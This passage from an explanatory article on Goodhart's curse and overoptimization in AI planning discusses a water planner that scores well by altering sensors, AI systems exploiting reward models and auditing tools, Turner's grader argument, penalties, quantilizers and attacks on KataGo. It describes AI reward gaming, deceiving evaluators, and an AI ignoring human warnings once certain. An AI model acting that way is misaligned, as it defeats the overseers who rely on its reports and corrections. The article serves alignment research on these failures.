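| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | −20.0 |

*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* finds a similar pattern in a toy simulation without a penalty, where a strong enough search does worse than choosing at random.

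*Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, applies the argument to uncertainty itself. Goodhart's curse is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the way optimizing a proxy selects for places where the proxy exceeds the true value. An AI that avoids uncertain options can still go wrong if it underestimates its uncertainty, or if it is rightly certain about its formal target but that target differs from what people want. The sensor plan is an example of the second problem, since the ensemble is right about the readings.

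The argument requires that such a plan exists, that the planner can find it, and that its penalized score beats that of the best good plan. A stronger search also finds better repairs, and a repair with a penalized score above 14 would beat the sensor plan. According to Arbital, nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse.

### When a system has a reason to exploit its evaluator

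*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, asks when a main AI system would exploit a helper model that trains or checks it. The main system needs the ability to do so, which depends on its computing power and what it knows about the helper. It also needs an incentive. The essay gives these subjective ratings:

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
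|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Helping people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Providing behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answering questions from copies of itself, whose combined answers train the main system | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A reward model is in the riskiest group because training directly rewards the main system for raising the reward model's score. An ordinary training algorithm can find the reward model's errors even if the main system doesn't intend to deceive. An auditing tool is safer if its results don't affect training. But if developers adjust the system and try again whenever it fails an audit, they are also selecting for systems that fool the tool.

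The essay warns against simply trusting an ensemble, because inputs that fool one model often fool others, and a capable system could combine tricks aimed at different members. It recommends using several different kinds of checks, such as adversarial tests and tools that inspect the system's internal workings. If one check isn't fooled, it can raise an alarm, but averaging the checks' outputs could hide it.

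### Turner's argument against maximizing a grader

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, partly with Garrett Baker, argued that the mistake is the design itself, in which an actor proposes plans to a grader and its main goal is a high score. Such an actor has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. It can do this without tampering with any hardware, because a plan can exploit an error in the grader's judgment.

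Turner compares two children. One wants to work hard, and the other wants plans that his mother would evaluate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that his mother rates plans more highly if they involve a gym teacher she has a crush on. If he gets smart enough, he might find a strange action that makes his model of her output a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

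This argument applies directly to penalties and ensembles. Turner argues that marking down suspicious plans doesn't help unless the resulting score is adequate for every plan the actor could think of. Turner also advises against adding graders to solve the problem. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

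Turner offers no proof of these judgements. One reason Turner gives is that simple goals don't seem to help, since a secure grader for planting flowers looks about as hard to build as one for human values. However, Turner accepts that the problem should be mild if the actor can choose only from a very small set of actions. FAR.AI's essay similarly notes that programmers can build an unbeatable tic-tac-toe player.

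Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide its planning but are not what it maximizes. In one sketch, an agent that wants to make diamonds considers five changes to its plan at a time and accepts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. The agent can still misjudge a plan, but it has no reason to look for plans it would misjudge, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds. If the water planner valued people having water, it would reject the sensor plan as soon as it understood that the plan supplied no water.

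### Replies to Turner

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that instilled values can be wrong in much the same way a grader can. Suppose an agent makes a picture of diamonds and its trainers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The agent may learn to value pictures, and it will then pursue them with all its ability. Similarly, training the water planner on sensor readings could teach it to value high readings instead of water.

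Shah also argued that the conflict can persist inside the agent. If Turner's diamond maker finds a more efficient process that leaves impurities, its search for efficiency leads it to borderline cases of its own concept of a diamond, and it has to spend effort making that concept more precise. Turner answered that this agent is motivated to avoid such errors, while a system that maximizes a grader is motivated to find them.

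Steven Byrnes objected that the conflict may still exist but be harder to see, because the agent pursues diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from diamonds as the programmer understands them. The agent may then find a solution that it considers clever but the programmer considers a loophole. After further discussion, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement with Byrnes to unclear writing, and clarified that the objection is to making a grader's output the main thing an agent optimizes, not to using a grader to compare plans.

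Charles Foster defended part of Turner's argument, saying that training can instill the wrong goal in either design, but that the actor and grader have an additional problem because they work against each other. Shah replied in a related exchange that the size of the problems matters more than their number, so two small errors could do less harm than one large one.

Shah pointed out that the planning loop in the diamond sketch keeps changing the plan to raise an evaluator's output, which looks like the behaviour Turner rejects. Turner's answer is that the agent evaluates the diamonds it predicts, whereas it would be maximizing a grader if it tried to raise its own future rating of the plan. An agent that works this way wouldn't deliberately deceive itself, but a wide search could still find a plan whose diamonds it overestimates.

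How widely an agent searches therefore matters whatever its goals are. Wei Dai observed that considering more plans makes both brilliant ideas and disastrous mistakes more likely. Vivek Hebbar suggested that an agent could recognize this danger and decide not to search widely for the highest-scoring plan. The agent would need to know that its evaluator has such errors, but it would not need to know where they are.

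Turner's argument also has limited bearing on most methods in this field. It concerns what a trained agent tries to do, and explicitly excludes using a grader to reward an agent during training. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can favour overrated outputs whatever the policy's goals are. If Turner is right, a trained agent would not need a grader that is secure against every plan it later considers, but its developers would still need training rewards accurate enough to instill the right values.

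### A lower bound that holds for every plan

The strongest argument for penalties is that a valid lower bound holds however hard the planner searches. If the chosen plan has a lower bound of 4, its true value is at least 4. A stronger search cannot lower this guarantee and may raise it by finding a plan with a higher bound.

If every error is normally distributed and the value model estimates its standard deviation correctly, the margin needed grows very slowly with the number of plans. A 95% chance that every bound holds requires a margin of 5.3 standard deviations for a million plans, 7.4 for a trillion and 21.4 for 10¹⁰⁰, so the number of plans is a fairly minor obstacle.

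The sensor plan breaks the assumption behind these numbers. The value model overrates it by 35 points, or 70 times its estimated uncertainty. Increasing λ would block the other plans first:

- The new valve falls below the value of doing nothing when λ exceeds 2.25.
- Doubling the pressure does so at 2.4.
- Repairing the pipes does so at 10.
- Altering the sensors does so only at 30.

For λ between 10 and 30, only the sensor plan still looks better than doing nothing. At λ = 2, a valid bound would require an uncertainty of at least 17.5 for that plan, so the uncertainty estimate itself has to change.

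Defenders of penalties therefore need the bound to hold for every plan the planner might choose. The *AISC team report*, from a project on milder forms of optimization, argues that maximizing expected value is always the best procedure for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal, but that the results can be very sensitive to the agent's starting assumptions. Arbital similarly warns that a wide search would find large flaws in those assumptions or in the estimated variances.

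Some guarantees hold against any search within a narrow range. FAR.AI's essay cites an image classifier that provably gave the right answer for 77.8% of images after any alteration up to a certain size. When alterations could be three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. A plan to change how a city's water system works departs much further from past examples than an invisible change to a photograph does.

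### Limiting the search

Developers can also limit the optimizer. A quantilizer ranks options from a base distribution, such as the plans that a careful engineer might propose, and picks at random from the best fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If q is 1%, the water planner would choose the sensor plan at most once in 10,000 decisions. That limit holds however many plans it examines, whereas taking the best of 10 million would almost guarantee the sensor plan.

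Like the χ² penalty, a quantilizer also makes excellent plans unlikely if they are equally rare. Its small risk of choosing the sensor plan in any one decision grows to a 63% chance of choosing it at least once over 10,000 independent decisions.

The discussion under *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* includes the objection that mild optimization weakens the selection of errors but doesn't remove it. That is correct for a quantilizer, but a fixed q still bounds the harm per decision if bad plans are rare in the base distribution. Turner questions that condition, asking what the base distribution should be and whether any choice would be both safe and useful. A careful engineer's plans might rarely involve the sensors, but a much more capable planner's might do so often, and then a bound based on the engineer's plans would no longer apply.

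FAR.AI's essay suggests limiting adaptation during training by periodically returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint and training it again with the latest evaluator. The evaluator would then only have to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. Comparing the new system with the old one might also reveal where the old one had exploited an error. This would help only with mistakes that the developers correct in the evaluator between rounds.

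### Deferring when uncertain

A penalty can also reject good ideas just because they are new. The planner could instead ask people or run a small test. Roger Dearnaley suggests subtracting about five standard deviations from the estimated reward, then looking for a safe way to investigate any promising but uncertain plan. The penalty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

In the water example, suppose the planner refers any promising plan with an uncertainty above 2 to an engineer. The engineer tries the new valve on one street, finds that it works and approves it. Testing higher pressure on a short pipe shows that pipes could burst. The company gains 4 points over the ordinary repairs and avoids the disaster. But the sensor plan has an uncertainty of only 0.5, so the engineer never sees it. Subtracting five standard deviations wouldn't stop it either, since its score would still be 12.5.

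Learning can make this gap worse. Arbital gives the example of an AI that defines human values through some property of human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's warnings as useful evidence. Later it scans a brain, becomes certain about the property and concludes that people should receive heroin. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI was cautious because it was uncertain. Once it is certain, it learns nothing new about its target when people shout "stop".

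If the uncertainty is permanent, human warnings can't change the AI's estimate either. If it is also large enough to cover every possible mistake, the AI may never act. Developers might then exempt situations that look safe, but a strong search could exploit mistakes in those exemptions.

An engineer who had to approve every selected plan would catch the sensor plan if its description made clear what it did. FAR.AI's essay warns that a system trained against human feedback may learn to deceive people or exploit the reward model faster than they can correct it. Independent measurements are harder to manipulate. If inspectors regularly tested the pressure at randomly chosen homes, altering the sensors would no longer hide the failure. But inspections after the plan has started help only if the company can reverse the damage in time.

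### What experiments on present models show

Penalties prevented overoptimization in some experiments on language models and failed in others, but none of those experiments used a planner that could study its evaluator and deliberately work around the uncertainty estimate.

Gao and colleagues found that their larger policy began to overoptimize at about the same point as their smaller one, so greater capability doesn't necessarily lead to more exploitation. But they trained both policies with the same procedure, and extending that result to a planner that invents new strategies would be speculation.

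Games provide stronger evidence that a capable system can have errors that others can exploit. FAR.AI's essay describes attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a neural network's evaluations with a search through future moves. The researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. A later opponent still won 76% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 were enough for strongly superhuman play.

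These attacks show that high ability and extensive search don't guarantee robustness, and that an attacker doesn't need more computing power than its target. But KataGo didn't subtract an uncertainty penalty from its evaluations, so the attacks don't show whether one would have helped. A Go opponent also differs from a planner that chooses which plans its own value model scores.

FAR.AI's forecasts go beyond this evidence. In its essay, FAR.AI gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solving" it means that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI presents these as subjective probabilities and acknowledges that most of the research behind them was on how image classifiers handle slightly altered images.

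The outcome depends partly on whether value models improve as fast as the searches against them. If the water planner searched a million plans instead of a thousand, but a better value model left only one dangerous plan in a billion, the chance of finding one would still be 0.1%. FAR.AI's essay calls for measurements of how robustness grows with model size and training data, which could show whether such an improvement is realistic. For a penalty, the relevant measurement would be how often a seriously overrated plan also has low uncertainty when the search deliberately looks for such plans.
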